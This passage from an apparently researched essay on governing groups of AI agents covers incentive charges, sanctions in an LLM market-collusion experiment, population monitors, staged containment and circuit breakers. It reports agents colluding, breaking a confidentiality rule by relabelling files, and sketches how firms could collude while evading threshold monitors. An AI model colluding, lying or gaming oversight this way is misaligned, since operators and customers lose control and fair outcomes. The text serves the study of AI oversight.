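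Groups of agents may agree even more often than groups of people. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared them with 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken. All members gave the same final answer, whether or not it was correct, in 51.1% of the human groups, 85.2% of the groups of ordinary chat models and 95.6% of the groups of reasoning models. The agents that failed to agree on a number probably did so because the choice was arbitrary, whereas a reasoning problem gives similar models the same reasons to choose an answer.

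Telling agents to give more weight to unusual claims could help with split facts but would make them easier to deceive. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent made decisions using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could detect the lies, but it wasn't told that a scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

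The filter that helped agents agree on a number discards the most unusual proposals. When each agent knows only some of the facts, the agent with the unusual proposal may be the one that knows the decisive fact. A governor could instead have every agent add its facts and their sources to a shared list before any agent states a preference. The group would then see all four reasons for Y, and it could check a suspicious claim without deciding how far to trust the agent that made it.

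## Can incentives align agents where prohibitions fail?

In the earlier example, four agents all chose a shared server over private ones. A job takes n minutes on the shared server when n agents use it, and 4.5 minutes on a private server. The agents waited 16 minutes in total, when the best possible total was 13. A governor could ban two of them from the shared server, but it would have to decide which two, and decide again whenever the jobs changed. It could instead charge each agent on the shared server for the delay it causes the others.

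When n agents share the server, each adds one minute to the wait of the other n − 1, so the charge is n − 1 minutes. An agent's full cost is then n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1:

| Agents sharing | Wait | Charge | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

A second agent joins because 3 is less than 4.5, but a third stays away because 5 is more. Two agents share the server, and the total wait is 13 minutes, the lowest possible. The charge lowers an agent's score but adds no waiting time itself. The two agents on private servers now wait 4.5 minutes instead of the earlier 4. The governor could credit each of them with half a minute from the charges it collects, and all four agents would still make the same choices.

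The same kind of charge undoes Braess's paradox, in which adding a shortcut with no delay lengthens every trip from 3/2 to 2. If a fraction x of the traffic uses a narrow stretch, the delay and the charge there are both x, so the full cost is 2x. When traffic splits evenly between the two original routes, a narrow stretch costs 1, the same as a wide one. The shortcut then saves nothing, and trips take 3/2 again.

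### Difference rewards

The computer scientists David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer reached the same result while looking for a way to give each learning agent a reward that serves the goal of the whole system. In *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011), they define the "wonderful life utility", named after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, as the system's performance minus what its performance would have been if the agent had never existed. Researchers now usually call this a difference reward.

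On the shared server, n agents wait n² minutes in total. Without one of them, the others would wait (n − 1)² minutes in total. The difference is n² − (n − 1)² = 2n − 1, which equals the agent's own wait plus the charge. For an agent on a private server, the difference is 4.5 minutes.

*Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* gives the general form:

agent's reward = G(all choices) − D(all choices except the agent's own)

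Here G is the system's result, and D can be any function of the other agents' choices. When an agent changes its own choice, D stays the same, so the agent's reward rises or falls by exactly as much as G. The agent therefore can't gain at the system's expense.

D could even be zero, which would give every agent the system's whole result as its reward. But an agent among thousands would struggle to learn from this, because its reward might fall after a good choice if others chose badly. Subtracting the result the system would have had without the agent removes much of that noise.

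*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* compared the two rewards in a simulation where agents choose which night to visit a bar that is best when moderately full. On average over 50 runs, both rewards led to the best possible attendance. When only one night of the week counted, agents with the system-wide reward took 1,250 weeks to reach it, five times as long as agents with the difference reward. When all seven nights counted, they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents with the difference reward.

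To calculate the charge on the server, the governor must know how many agents use it and how much each one slows the others. It doesn't need to know how long the private servers take, because an agent on the shared server doesn't change those times. But nobody can observe what would have happened without a given agent, so the governor needs a model, which may be wrong. If the governor assumed that each job delays the others by only half a minute, a third agent's wait and charge would add up to 3 + 1 = 4, so it would join, and the total wait would rise to 13.5 minutes.

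An operator that builds its own agents can write the charge into their objectives. *Solving DCOPs in Self-optimising Multi-Agent Systems by Extending the Local Objective Functions* (Niemann and Müller-Schloer, 2013) proposes steering agents this way because it avoids adding a separate decision procedure to each one. When other companies supply the agents, the governor can't rewrite their objectives and has to attach consequences to their actions from outside.

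### A market with public sanctions

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested such consequences in *Institutional AI*, published in January 2026. Two firms, each run by a language model, make products A and B. Every round, each firm decides how many units of A and B to make, up to 100 in total. The first firm makes A for $40 and B for $50, and the second has the opposite costs. The price of a product falls as total output rises. In the 2024 study whose game they replicate, the price is $100 minus half the number of units.

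With these numbers, competing firms would each make about 47 units of the product they can produce more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both prices would be about $63, and each firm would earn $1,444 per round. If the firms divided the market, each would make 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other. Prices would rise to $70, and each firm would earn $1,800. Either firm could then earn an extra $200 in a round by selling 20 units of the other firm's product, so the division lasts only if both expect to earn more by continuing it.

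The agents can't talk to each other, but they see up to 30 rounds of market history and keep notes. Their prompts tell them to maximise long-run profit. The researchers compared three regimes:

- Ungoverned: the agents receive no rules about competition.
- Constitutional: the prompt forbids collusion, market division and restricting output, and warns that someone may monitor the firms. Nothing happens if they disobey.
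- Institutional: a governor watches the market and applies sanctions from a public governance graph.

The governance graph is a file that lists the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts active. It can receive a warning, then fines, and finally a suspension, during which it can't produce. The fine is 35% of the firm's profit for the round, rising to 75% and 100% for repeated violations, with a minimum of $200.

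Firms can also recover from penalties. Warnings and suspensions expire, and two rounds of good conduct earn a credit that lowers the fine by one level. This matters most for a firm fined 100%, because it keeps nothing in that round however it behaves and only the chance to recover gives it a reason to change.

Two programs, the Oracle and the Controller, run the system. The Oracle checks the evidence against fixed thresholds, without using a language model. It looks for firms that change output in the same direction at once, quantities that stay unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and a firm specialising in one product. The Controller applies only the sanctions that the graph allows, and it logs each one. Every round, both firms receive a notice with their status, any penalties and advice on how to recover.

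In a companion paper, *Institutional AI: A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that well-calibrated sanctions make the best outcome for the system an equilibrium. The expected sanction must be at least as large as the gain from collusion. In the example, dividing the market earns a firm an extra $356 per round, while a 35% fine on $1,800 costs $630. If the fine applied in the same round, it would deter the firm when the chance of detection was above about 57%. With a 75% fine, that threshold would fall to about 26%.

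### Results by model pair

The researchers ran each regime 90 times, with three models in every possible pairing. They sorted the outcomes into tiers from 0, no evidence of collusion, to 4, severe collusion. The tiers depend on how far one firm dominates each product and how far each firm specialises, compared with ordinary competition. Full market division would count as severe. These are the mean tiers:

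| Models | Ungoverned | Constitutional | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Two GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| All runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

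Severe collusion occurred in 50% of ungoverned runs, 44.4% of runs with the written prohibition, and 5.6% of runs with the governance graph. The graph lowered the mean collusion tier for every pair of agents. The prohibition clearly lowered it for two Grok agents but raised it for two GPT-5 Mini agents, so it did not reliably improve results overall.

Over the 90 runs, the governor issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine runs passed without any enforcement. The system therefore worked more by repeatedly correcting violations than by deterring them with the threat of sanctions.

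Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that a market with two firms leaves out contracts, private information and new competitors. They recommend tests with more firms and with direct communication, and they warn that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. They chose the size of the fines and credits in pilot runs, then kept them unchanged in the new runs used for the results, which makes it less likely that they picked a lucky configuration.

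The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the fines. The notices also reminded firms every round to "diversify across commodities", while the written prohibition never changed. A fourth regime with the notices but no fines would have separated the two effects.

It's also unclear whether customers benefited, because the paper reports no prices. Total profit fell by 16%, from $79,829 to $66,815, but the fines account for part of that. The paper also gives a "profit excess" of 26.6 without governance and 22.1 with it, but these figures appear to compare a whole run's profit with the competitive profit from a single round. Two competing firms would together earn about $2,889 per round, and 79,829/2,889 − 1 is 26.6. The measure would therefore be well above zero even under perfect competition, so it isn't evidence that profits stayed far above the competitive level.

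### Do written prohibitions always fail?

No independent team appears to have repeated this experiment, but related ones give a more mixed picture. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) and Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested prohibitions on pairs of agents that set prices instead of quantities. The table shows average prices relative to the competitive level:

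| Model | Without prohibition | With prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | +13% | +29% |
| GPT-5.4 | +5.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | +57% | −29% |

The small DeepSeek model raised its prices so far that both customers and sellers were worse off. GPT-5.4 obeyed the prohibition, and GPT-5-mini went further, selling close to cost, though that result comes from only five runs. In the quantity game, by contrast, two GPT-5-mini agents colluded more under a prohibition. One possible reason is that an agent setting prices can obey just by charging less, while a firm in the quantity game that makes one product more cheaply has an ordinary business reason to concentrate on it and may not recognise this as market division.

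The wording of a prohibition also matters. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) had an agent choose between an internal and an external specialist for work on a confidential file. Choosing the external specialist earned more points, but the agent needed approval or an authorised clean-up of the file before sending it. In 384 episodes per condition, agents broke the rule 46 times when nobody had told them about it, 27 times with a brief prompt, and never with a detailed one.

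In this experiment, a clear prohibition worked better than a badly designed software check. A check that relied on the file's current label let 22 violations through, because agents could change the label by transforming the file. A check that traced the original permission stopped every violation.

Abdullah X also varied the reward for using the internal specialist. When it equalled the reward for using the external one, agents never broke the rule, even without being told about it. When it was a fifth as large, they broke the rule in 20.8% of episodes. Making the permitted option more attractive may therefore prevent some violations without any sanctions.

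Even an effective prohibition works only while it is in the prompt. Keppo and colleagues point out that firms may have no incentive to include one, and that regulators would find it hard to check whether they had. According to *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), automatically optimising agents' prompts led to stable tacit collusion that carried over to new markets. If a firm lets software rewrite its prompts to raise profits, the software might remove a prohibition without anyone at the firm deciding to.

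Fines don't always work either. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* also tested a language model "Warden" that fined two DeepSeek sellers. On a scale where 0 is competitive profit and 1 is monopoly profit, the sellers' profits fell from 0.44 to 0.39, a drop that may be due to chance. But the Warden had instructions to fine as little as possible, and its fines took only a few percent of profits. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' lightest fine took 35%, so the size of the fines may explain the difference in results.

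### Agents that game the measure

In *Institutional AI*, the Oracle's evidence and the researchers' collusion tiers both rely heavily on dominance and specialisation. The governor therefore penalised much the same patterns that the researchers later used to measure success. Firms could collude in a way that avoids both the penalties and the measurement.

Suppose each firm gradually cuts its output from 47 and 27 units to 38 and 22. The proportions barely change, so neither firm dominates or specialises more than under competition. Prices still rise to $70, as they do with full market division, and each firm earns $1,580 per round instead of $1,444. This outcome would count as tier 0, and the Oracle would probably miss it if the firms made their cuts at different times. The governance graph didn't measure output restriction, although the written prohibition explicitly banned it.

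Since the paper reports neither prices nor output, we can't tell whether any agents did this. A governor could compare prices with an estimate of the competitive price, but it would need to know the firms' costs and the demand for their products. Researchers know these in a simulation, but a regulator often has to rely on what firms tell it.

Changing market conditions can make collusion harder without setting a threshold that agents can game. In Keppo and colleagues' main experiments with DeepSeek models, two patient sellers kept prices 22% above the competitive level. This markup fell to 10% when one seller pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one couldn't see its competitor's past prices. The markup was 3% with five sellers, but it was higher with three sellers than with two. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference because the smaller one tended to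 follow the larger one's prices.

### Agents with nothing to lose

A fine affects an agent's choices only if the agent's objective includes what the fine takes away. The firms in the market game had to maximise profit, so losing profit mattered. The retailer's agent from an earlier section only had to keep products available, so it could ignore a fine on its department's budget. An agent that exists for a single task has no later rounds in which to pay a fine or regain good standing.

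The governor could penalise the agent's owner instead. If a company is fined for its agents' violations, it has a reason to replace the agents or change their instructions. Within one company, a fine only moves money between departments, so it is less effective unless managers judge departments by their budgets.

Suspension doesn't depend on the agent's objective, but it stops useful work. If the company suspends the laboratory's purchasing agent, the laboratory may run out of chemicals. A governor could do something less drastic, such as slowing access to a shared server or reducing the agent's authority after violations, which the next section discusses.

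*Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that governance of AI agents must rely entirely on formal sanctions, because we can't assume that agents have the moral commitments or concern for reputation that support human institutions. This seems too strong, since GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini obeyed a prohibition that carried no sanctions in the pricing experiments, though an operator can't assume that every model will. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) more cautiously recommends treating principles from human institutions as hypotheses to test on agents.

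### False identities and fair shares

Suppose three companies compete for the 12 approvals a governor can grant each hour. Two companies have two agents each, while the third registers eight. If the governor gives each agent an equal share, the third company gets eight approvals and the others get two each. Security researchers call this use of multiple identities a Sybil attack.

Fernandez (2026), in *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems*, claims that when agents compete for permission to act, no rule can be fair, efficient and strategy-proof at once. Here, a rule is fair if each owner gets an equal share, and strategy-proof if owners can't gain by misrepresenting themselves, which in this case means adding agents.

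The proof establishes a narrower result, that governors can't guarantee either fairness or strategy-proofness when they don't know who controls each agent. This is convincing because, no matter how such a governor divides approvals among N agents, the m agents with the largest shares together get at least m/N of the approvals, and one owner might control all m.

Fairness and strategy-proofness fail for the same reason, so the two goals don't conflict. If the governor knows who owns the agents, it can give each company four approvals, however many agents the company has. Fernandez proves that such quotas achieve both goals. The simulations mainly confirm the arithmetic. With four honest agents and eight controlled by one attacker, the attacker got 66.7% of approvals when the governor ignored ownership and 33.3% with quotas per owner. Without quotas, the attacker's share rose from 20% to 80%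 as its agents increased from one to 16.

Fernandez never defines efficiency or includes it in a proof. If efficiency means using all available capacity, the quotas meet all three goals whenever each company has at least four requests. If it means approving the most valuable actions, it can conflict with equal shares even when everyone is honest, for example when one company has 12 urgent requests and the others have only trivial ones. The claim that all three goals can't be met together therefore doesn't follow, although an operator may still have to choose between equal shares and the most valuable actions.

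An operator that gives up equal shares can combine efficiency with honest reporting. Suppose one approval is left, worth 9 points to one agent, 6 to another and 2 to a third. The governor gives it to the agent that reports the highest value and charges that agent the second-highest report. If all three are honest, the first agent wins and pays 6, the benefit the others lose because it won. If the second agent falsely claimed 10, it would win but pay 9 for something worth only 6 to it. This is another charge for the harm an agent causes others, and again it works only if the points matter to the agent.

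Quotas per owner also depend on Fernandez's assumption that the population of agents is fixed and the governor knows who owns each one. A company can usually ensure this for its own agents by issuing their credentials. In an open market, someone could set up eight companies with one agent each, and quotas per owner would fail just as quotas per agent did.

To set the right charge for the shared server, the governor also has to know who owns the agents. Suppose only two agents need a server, and both belong to the same company. If they share, they wait 4 minutes in total. The governor also charges each of them 1 minute for delaying the other, although the company already bears that delay, so sharing counts as 6 minutes. Moving one agent to a private server counts as only 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 minutes, so the company would move it, and the agents would wait 5.5 minutes in total instead of 4. The governor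 could waive the charge for delays between agents with the same owner, but separate companies would then gain by pretending that their agents all belonged to one owner.

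## How is trouble in the whole detected, and what should be stopped?

In the market experiment, the governor could fine the two firms only because it compared what both were producing. A bank needs a similar comparison to notice that its lending agents together refuse one group of customers far too often. A population monitor makes this comparison by measuring the joint behaviour of many agents instead of checking each one separately.

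De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues at the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander designed a governance system called ARIA around such monitors. They published it in September 2026 as a research proposal and don't claim that Santander uses anything like it.

### Equal treatment, unequal results

Their argument starts with a counterexample, in which agents pass every individual check and still break a rule for the whole:

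1. Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one group has thin files, meaning short credit records.
2. Each agent estimates an applicant's creditworthiness. The estimate is less certain when the file is thin.
3. To be careful, the agent lowers the estimate in proportion to its uncertainty, so score = estimate − λ × uncertainty. The number λ expresses how cautious the agent is.
4. The agent approves every applicant whose score reaches a threshold.
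5. A monitor checks that any two applicants with the same score get the same decision. They always do.

Applicants with thin files still get fewer loans, because they lose more points in step 3. Take ten applicants from each group, with estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and a threshold of 0.45. If the uncertainty is 0.30 for long records and 0.65 for thin files, the agents approve these numbers:

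| Caution (λ) | Approved, long records | Approved, thin files | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.3 |
| 2.0 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 |

In the last row the gap disappears because nobody gets a loan. Measuring only the gap would show a perfect result, so the monitor should also track total approvals.

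A single agent using this rule would produce the same gap, so the counterexample has more to do with what the check measures than with how agents interact. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues also describe their credit case as mainly a matter of measurement quality and shared signals. Having many agents does make the gap harder to find, though. Suppose each agent approves 50% of applicants with long records and 45% of those with thin files, and handles 50 applicants from each group. Chance typically shifts the difference between one agent's two rates by about 10 percentage points, twice the real gap. Pooling the decisions of 200 such agents reduces that shift to about 0.7 points, which makes the 5-point gap easy to see.

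In a simulation with 200 agents and 400 time steps, the agents adjusted their caution in response to a shared signal about the bank's losses. The system-wide rule was that the gap must not exceed 0.05. Over 20 runs with different random seeds, the average gap grew from 0.05 to 0.41 without any violation of the local check. With a population monitor, the governor intervened whenever the gap exceeded the limit. It reduced the authority of a tenth of the agents and applied a correction that grew with the excess. This held the gap at 0.052, just above the limit.

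The simulation's settings raise each agent's caution by about 0.012 per step on average, so the gap was bound to widen without intervention. The intervention was also idealised, since the governor always had an exact measurement of the gap and could act at once. If the gap grew evenly from 0.05 to 0.41, a delay of 20 steps would add another 0.018 before the governor acted. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues leave such delays, wrong group labels and the cost to the bank's business for field tests, which they haven't carried out. They don't report how much of the improvement came from reducing authority and how much from the correction.

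### Comparing behaviour with what is expected

The credit monitor knew which harm to look for. ARIA's other monitor looks for any departure from expected behaviour, in the hope that agents start to act unusually before they do damage. It compares the observed shares of different decisions with the shares that a reference model predicts:

M₂ = 1 − D / ln 2

Here D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of shares are. If pᵢ is the observed share of decision i, qᵢ the expected share and mᵢ the average of the two, then

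D = ½ × sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ × sum of qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ)

M₂ is 1 when observed and expected behaviour match exactly, and 0 when they have nothing in common.

Suppose a bank expects its agents to approve 60% of applications, refer 30% to a human and refuse 10%. One week they approve 30%, refer 60% and still refuse 10%, so a monitor that counted only refusals would not detect the change. The averages of the expected and actual shares are 45%, 45% and 10%. Because the first two shares have swapped, both halves of the formula are equal, and D = 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.45) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45) = 0.051. M₂ is then 1 − 0.051/0.693, or about 0.93.

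De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues tested this on simulated agents with eight kinds of action, one of them forbidden. In half of 200 episodes, behaviour drifted in two phases. For 70 steps, only the mix of the seven permitted actions changed. The forbidden action then became more common, and a violation began when its share reached 10%. The researchers compared M₂ with a monitor that watched only the forbidden action, setting both to raise false alarms in at most 5% of the episodes without drift. The median warning came 65 steps before the violation with M₂ and 12 steps before it with the other monitor.

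Both monitors eventually detected every drift, so their results differ only in timing, which depends heavily on the 70 harmless steps that the researchers put first. If agents went straight to the forbidden action, M₂ would lose most of its advantage. The paper makes no claim beyond this kind of drift, and it lists several simpler statistical tests for changed behaviour that M₂ has not yet outperformed.

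M₂ can miss serious harm if the bank chooses the wrong categories. Suppose agents used to approve 50 of 100 applicants with long records and 50 of 100 with thin files, and now approve 70 and 30. They still approve 100 of 200, so M₂ stays at 1 unless the bank counts the two groups separately. M₂ can also drop for legitimate reasons, such as when a new product attracts different customers. The bank then has to update the reference model, but if the model updates itself too readily, a slow drift will count as normal. ARIA keeps the reference fixed during each evaluation period and preserves the old version for auditors.

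Other monitors in the design detect earlier signs of trouble. One counts how often agents come close to the limits of their authority without crossing them. Another checks whether different agents treat similar cases alike. A third maps which agents share models, data or tools, because those agents are likely to fail together.

### From closer monitoring to a full stop

Once a monitor signals trouble, the governor has to decide how much to restrict. Containment in ARIA has four steps, which might look like this at the bank:

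| Step | What the governor does | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Samples more decisions and alerts a person | All lending |
| Reduced authority | Requires human approval for refusals | Approvals, and refusals after a delay |
| Isolation | Moves the agent to a sandbox, where its decisions have no effect | Other agents' work |
| Shutdown | Ends the agent's work in a controlled way | Only what people or other systems can take over |

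MI9, the Barclays system described earlier, also restricts agents in stages. ARIA links the second step to five levels of authority. At the highest level, an agent acts alone and people review its work afterwards. At the middle level, it acts alone within tight limits and is constantly monitored. At the lowest, a person reviews every output before it takes effect. A violation can lower an agent's level immediately, but raising it again requires formal human approval, a time limit and, for important decisions, independent evidence.

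This asymmetry is cautious, but it means needless restrictions take up a lot of staff time. If each of the bank's 200 agents handles 50 applications a day and the governor puts a tenth of them under human approval, people have to decide 1,000 applications a day. At ten minutes each, that is full-time work for about 21 people. These reviewers also need to be skilled. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues warn that credit analysts who haven't used their own judgement for years can't meaningfully review an agent's, so the design requires reviewers to practise regularly on realistic cases.

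Choosing which agents to restrict is harder when all of them contribute to the harm. If one lending agent refuses far more thin-file applicants than the rest, the governor can isolate it. But in the simulation, a shared signal made every agent more cautious, so restricting a tenth of them addressed the harm but not its cause. Correcting the signal might have solved the problem without stopping any agents. The map of shared models, data and tools could help a governor find such a cause.

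ARIA also assumes that all important actions pass through enforcement points and that the governor can measure and respond before serious harm occurs. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues say a company should narrow or reject the design where these assumptions fail.

### How rare false alarms add up

When real trouble is rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if the monitor is almost always right. Suppose a company runs 10,000 checks a day, and 10 of them involve real trouble. The monitors catch 90% of real trouble and raise a false alarm in 1% of the harmless checks. That gives 9 justified alarms and about 100 false ones, so roughly 92% of the alarms are false. If each alarm shut an agent down, there would be about 100 needless shutdowns a day.

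Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would still leave about 10 needless shutdowns, more than the number of justified ones, and a stricter threshold usually misses more real trouble. The M₂ test allows false alarms in up to 5% of episodes, so if an episode lasted a day, a bank with 100 such monitors could expect up to five false alarms a day.

These numbers are a reason to contain trouble in steps. With 11 false alarms for every real one, a step is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents costs more than 11 times as much as using it needlessly. Closer monitoring that costs €20 each time must prevent more than €220 of harm per real alarm, while a shutdown that costs €20,000 must prevent more than €220,000. Closer monitoring can also filter the alarms. If a second look clears 95 of the 100 false alarms and none of the real ones, the next step applies to 9 cases of real trouble and only 5 harmless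 ones. The second look takes time, so a governor should hold back irreversible actions until it is finished.

Small samples cause false alarms too. If the bank's approvals fall from 60% to 55% and its referrals rise from 30% to 35%, M₂ drops only to 0.998. Chance alone produces a drop at least that large roughly 9% of the time in samples of 400 decisions, and nearly 80% of the time in samples of 40. A threshold that works during busy hours could therefore set off frequent false alarms at night, when samples are smaller.

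The Korea Exchange opened an after-hours market in September 2026. Its rules stop trading in a share for two minutes after an abnormal price swing. Korea JoongAng Daily's *KRX after-hours market triggers volatility brakes 1,600 times on debut* reports 1,637 of these stops in the first four-hour session, compared with about 400 in the regular session that day. Overall, prices swung less than they had during the day, but so few people were trading that even small orders could move a price far enough to trigger a stop.

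### Stopping a whole market

Stock exchanges have long experience with stopping an entire system of interacting traders, many of which are now computer programs. In October 1987 the Dow Jones index of US shares fell 22.6% in one day, and the exchanges responded with circuit breakers, rules that halt all trading after a steep fall. Under current US rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes at 13%. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards. At 20%, the market closes for the rest of the day.

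The 7% halt occurred four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread:

| Date | Start of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) shows how hard it is to stop everything at once. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, wrote it at the request of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The exchanges halted more than 9,000 shares and funds in time. But the futures exchange CME didn't receive the automatic signal and relied on a conference call, so it stopped about a minute late each time. Traders exchanged around 4,400 contracts in those minutes. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades that reached them after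 the halts had begun. The exchanges had these problems even though they test the procedure four times a year, so a company that has never tested its emergency stop should expect worse.

The MWCB Working Group concludes that the halts seem to have calmed the market without causing harm. Prices became steadier soon after trading resumed, and every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. However, the exchanges were judging their own rule, and prices might have settled without the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a comparison designed to isolate the effect of the halts and found more mixed results. Immediately after trading resumed, prices swung more and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But the halts also increased trading, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most.

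### Does a coming halt hasten the fall?

A circuit breaker may also change behaviour before it stops anything. If investors expect a halt, they may sell while they still can, which pushes the index towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

The MWCB Working Group found no sign that the 7% or 13% threshold pulled the market toward it. It notes that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March and then recovered, and that after the four halts it fell further but never reached 13%. BNN Bloomberg's *Stock tumult dredges up memories of COVID trading halts in U.S* (2025) describes a similar case, a fall of up to 5.97% in April 2025. These cases show that a threshold doesn't always pull the market all the way, but not whether it speeds up the fall. Three of the four halts also came within six minutes of the opening, which left hardly any time to observe how the market behaved as it neared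 the threshold.

Because there are few halts to study, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, examined how trading changes as the market nears the threshold for one. In their model, a halt is risky for investors because they can't react to news while it lasts. As a halt becomes more likely, fewer people want to hold shares, so prices have to fall further to attract buyers. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, describes their comparison of the model with data on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the threshold came closer, prices swung more, large drops became more likely and trading increased, much as the model predicts. However, a market that has already fallen 5% would probably be turbulent even without a circuit breaker, so part of the pattern may have another cause.

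Studies of the four halts disagree. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, from the exchanges' own industry group, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that the falls seemed to accelerate towards the threshold, but that it was difficult to say what would have happened otherwise. Four halts in ten days are too little evidence to settle the question. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, call circuit breakers "ill-understood and understudied".

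The evidence against thresholds that are too low or too close together is stronger. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt at 5% and a closure for the day at 7%. Both were triggered on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities then abolished the rule. Wang, Kim and colleagues, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices. In the United States in October 1997, a fall of 4.5% triggered the first halt and one of about 7% closed the market for the day. The small gap between the thresholds may have encouraged investors to sell after the first halt, before the market closed. SEC staff pointed out that the index had fallen by 4.5% on 11 earlier days since 1945, and the exchanges raised both thresholds.

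### Stopping only the programs

South Korea has a milder first step that is closer to containing agents. When share futures move by at least 5% for a minute, a rule called the sidecar suspends trading programs' orders in that direction for five minutes, while individual investors can keep placing ordinary orders. The Korea Times' *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (2026) reports 43 such suspensions on the main market, KOSPI, by late July 2026, compared with 26 in 2008. On two consecutive days that month, prices kept falling after the suspension until the whole market halted. Herald Business' *Kospi, not Kosdaq, was the market's biggest casualty* counts 15 full halts in KOSPI's history by then, nine of them in 2026. The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reports another on 6 November.

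Critics say that orders pile up during a suspension and then arrive all at once, and that traders rush to act before the threshold. Others think prices had risen too far and would have fallen anyway. We can't tell from the numbers which view is right. Suspensions outnumbered full halts by almost five to one, but that doesn't necessarily mean that many falls stopped early, because sidecars also apply when prices rise. The United States abolished its own sidecar in 1999, after the SEC found that such halts could make it harder for the market to find the right price.

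A magnet effect among a company's agents would require them to know the threshold and gain by acting before it is reached. The three purchasing agents could easily meet both conditions. Suppose the company freezes all orders once spending reaches €95,000 of the €100,000 budget, to keep the rest for emergencies. When spending reaches €90,000, each agent has a reason to order next month's supplies immediately, and those orders would bring the freeze sooner. The company could keep the threshold secret, as de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues do with ARIA's to make evasion harder, but then the departments couldn't plan for the freeze.

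Hong Kong's approach to sharp moves in single shares may suit the purchasing agents better. Trading continues for five minutes, but only within a fixed range of prices. The company could similarly lower the maximum order size as the budget runs down, from €6,000 to €2,000 and then to €500, so that there is no single cutoff the agents would gain by rushing to beat. According to Vereckey, Chen also advises regulators to look for direct signs that a market has stopped working properly, instead of relying on the price alone. For the purchasing agents, such signs might include duplicate orders or purchases that no department can explain. Heavy spending alone is a less reliable sign, since it may be appropriate in a week when three machines have broken down.

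## Should one central governor decide, or several?

So far, the governor has mostly been a single component that governs every agent. An operator could instead divide the work among governors at several levels, or have the agents govern one another.

Suppose a bank rents a data line between two cities. The network sends every message along two routes, and the device at the far end reads from the first. When a port on the first route fails, that device has to switch to the second. Someone then has to find a new backup route, because another failure would cut the bank off. Sifakis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks*, use this case to illustrate a hierarchy of agents. It compares with the two alternatives as follows:

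| | One central governor | Hierarchy | Agents that govern one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it sees | The whole network, if every report arrives | At each level, its own area and reports from below | Its own equipment and what neighbours tell it |
| How fast it acts | After a round trip and a queue | In milliseconds at the device, in seconds for a new route | At once when alone, after several rounds of messages when agents must agree |
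| If a link fails | A device that is cut off can't switch | The device switches but gets no new backup | Separated groups may make incompatible choices |
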